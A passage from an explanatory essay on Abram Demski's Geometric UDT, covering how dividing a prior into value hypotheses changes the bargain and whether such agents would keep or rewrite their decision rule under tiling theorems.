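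Suppose the agent in the one-agent deal is 99.9999% sure that it will have the easy values. It still refuses an offer that would almost certainly double its resources, because the hard values would lose 1 unit. Plain UDT could sacrifice everything for improbable values with enormous stakes. The bargain prevents such a sacrifice, but improbable values can still block a large gain.

If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, no policy improves on the default for all of them, so Geometric UDT keeps the default and does whatever the updateful agent does. Demski expects this to be common with machine-learning methods, which consider a very broad range of utility functions. He suggests that the policy might instead need to be Pareto-optimal only for a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, designed to include human values with very high probability. Values outside the coalition could lose, so the designer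 would have to decide which hypotheses are too improbable to protect.

### Which facts count as values

The result also depends on how the designer divides the prior. If, in the swap case with even odds, the designer replaces the rainbow hypothesis with four copies that differ only in an irrelevant detail, the unweighted product contains the rainbow gain four times, and the puppy score drops from 300 to 252. The weighted version avoids this because each copy's factor has a quarter of the original exponent, so the four multiply to the original factor. Demski says that weighting makes the result less dependent on the division. It doesn't remove the dependence, since if the designer merges puppies and rainbows into a single hypothesis, there is no bargaining and the agent just maximises expected utility.

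In February 2026 Demski built a broader account of agency around this choice. He argues that an agent found in nature is a collection of parts with related purposes, such as a shark's skin, which helps it glide through the water, or a heart, which pumps blood. Advice that suits such an agent shouldn't set its parts or its decisions against each other. One way to express this is to require that the agent's decisions together be Pareto-optimal with respect to what it might care about.

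Demski represents moral uncertainty by a random variable, a quantity whose value depends on which world is actual. Worlds with the same value of the variable belong to one hypothesis. If the variable has the same value in every world, there is only one hypothesis, and the agent follows plain UDT. Demski says that if the variable distinguishes worlds finely enough, the right behaviour is completely updateful. He also writes "updateful" for the case where the agent has no moral uncertainty left, but this must be a slip for "updateless", since his conclusion describes moral certainty as the fully updateless extreme.

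The division makes a difference when a machine faces both Omega's coin and the second version of puppies and rainbows. In this example, money is useful whichever good people value, and the machine keeps its default unless another option is better.

| The hypotheses distinguish | Counterfactual mugging | Puppies and rainbows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Pays | Makes only rainbows |
| What people value | Pays | Makes what people value |
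| What people value and how the coin landed | Refuses | Makes what people value |

When the hypotheses distinguish only what people value, each one includes both outcomes of the coin flip, and paying is worth $4,950 on average under each. The machine can therefore learn its values without giving up the benefits of being updateless about coins. When the hypotheses also distinguish how the coin landed, paying loses $100 under those that include tails, so the machine refuses. Demski thinks this refusal may be reasonable, because the agent wants its utility in the real world, and how the coin really landed can be part of its moral uncertainty.

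Even the finest division doesn't make the bargain completely updateful. In the symmetric version of the mugging, where the updateful agent refuses and gets nothing, paying on both sides gains $9,900 in each world, so the bargain selects it even when every world is a separate hypothesis. If we drop the bargain and require only Pareto-optimality, both paying and refusing are allowed in the original mugging under the finest division. Demski says that he hasn't completely worked out this picture and isn't certain of its details.

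He also acknowledges a drawback of UDT, which is that it needs a prior as well as the agent's present state of mind, while causal and evidential decision theory need only the present state to recommend an act. This affects his own proposal, Geometric UDT, because a designer who uses it has to supply a prior, a division of that prior into hypotheses and a default. He mentions one possible remedy, storing the prior in the agent's present state alongside its current beliefs, which would allow a form of open-minded updatelessness.

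### Whether the agent would keep its rule

An agent that can rewrite itself might replace its decision rule with one it expects to do better. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties isn't motivated to change them. They first prove that UDT 1.1, the version that compares whole policies, tiles. The proof needs one assumption, called Policy Fairness, that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. Under this assumption, Omega can reward a robot for what it does but not for the programming language it is written in.

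For any policy in which the robot rewires itself, there is another that produces the same behaviour without rewiring. It replaces each rewiring with an act that looks the same from outside, such as pretending to use a soldering iron, and directly includes the behaviour that the rewiring would have installed. By Policy Fairness, the two policies are worth the same. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a policy in which the robot modifies itself, although it may be indifferent.

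Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because a single calculation chooses the entire policy and no part of the agent has to trust another. A realistic agent can't work out in advance everything it will later do. They therefore turn to UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's 2009 version, which chooses an action separately for each observation. If one assumes that every action in a policy at least as good as the agent's own also looks at least as good by itself, UDT 1.0 doesn't prefer to modify itself either. But this comes close to assuming that the agent never fails to coordinate with itself. Their main theorem replaces that assumption, and Policy Fairness, with five others:

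- **Fine-Grained Fairness:** rewriting oneself to respond in a certain way is worth exactly as much as pretending to do so while already being disposed to respond that way.
- **Limited Self-Modification:** each rewriting changes the response to just one other observation, and can't force further rewriting.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax:** when the agent considers two of its actions together, knowing only that the other one belongs to the best pair lets it expect at least as much as the best pair is worth.
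- **Action Coordination:** the agent is certain that the other action that looks best by itself is also the one in the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure:** the agent is certain that it will take whichever action has the highest expected utility, without having to know which action that is.

Under these assumptions, UDT 1.0 doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action. Demski and colleagues call the limits on self-modification severe. They compare Faith in Joint Argmax to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they present the results as mathematical sketches.

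*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned working note that builds on this theorem, allows the agent to make errors in its estimates. An error in the faith assumption carries over to the conclusion without growing, and for a suitable learning agent the average error shrinks to zero. Further conditions are needed to make the agent stable. Its actions after different observations may have to be independent of each other, or it may have to settle for stability within a set of options that may exclude the best one. Alternatively, it can commit to trying every combination of actions repeatedly, though ever more rarely, but this doesn't help an agent that acts only once.

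None of this work treats learned values as a separate subject. The theorems in *Understanding Trust* use one prior and one utility function, but that function can depend on any fact about the world, including what people value. The theorems therefore cover a plain UDT value learner that meets their assumptions. One such learner is the machine that makes only rainbows, which would not choose to change its rule even after conclusive evidence that people value puppies, so an agent can be stable and still have a bad rule. The working note is less suited to value learners because it requires the agent to observe its rewards with limited noise, and a machine that is still learning what people value can't directly observe how well it is doing. *Seeking Collaborators* lists value uncertainty and fairness between different people's values as further steps, after results for agents whose values are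 fully specified. *Abram Demski*, a mentor profile from the research programme MATS, describes a different direction, which is to model when an updateful learner that stands for human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another that stands for progress in AI.

The theorems don't cover Geometric UDT as it stands, because its policy may not be the best one under the honest prior. If the machine in the second version of puppies and rainbows used that prior to evaluate rewriting itself, it would expect to gain 5 points by becoming a rainbow maker. So it must also use the bargain to evaluate changes to itself. The short proof for UDT 1.1 then applies if Policy Fairness holds under each value hypothesis separately. A self-modifying policy and its imitation would have the same score under every hypothesis, so the gains and their product would also be the same.

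The machine must also not recalculate the bargain once it has learned what people value. In the swap case, a machine in puppy-world makes 300 units' worth of rainbows for people who value puppies. If it recalculated with only the puppy hypothesis left, it would make 90 units' worth of puppies instead. A machine that would recalculate in either world gets 90 or 100 units instead of 300. Before it learns anything, it therefore has a reason under both hypotheses to rule out recalculating.
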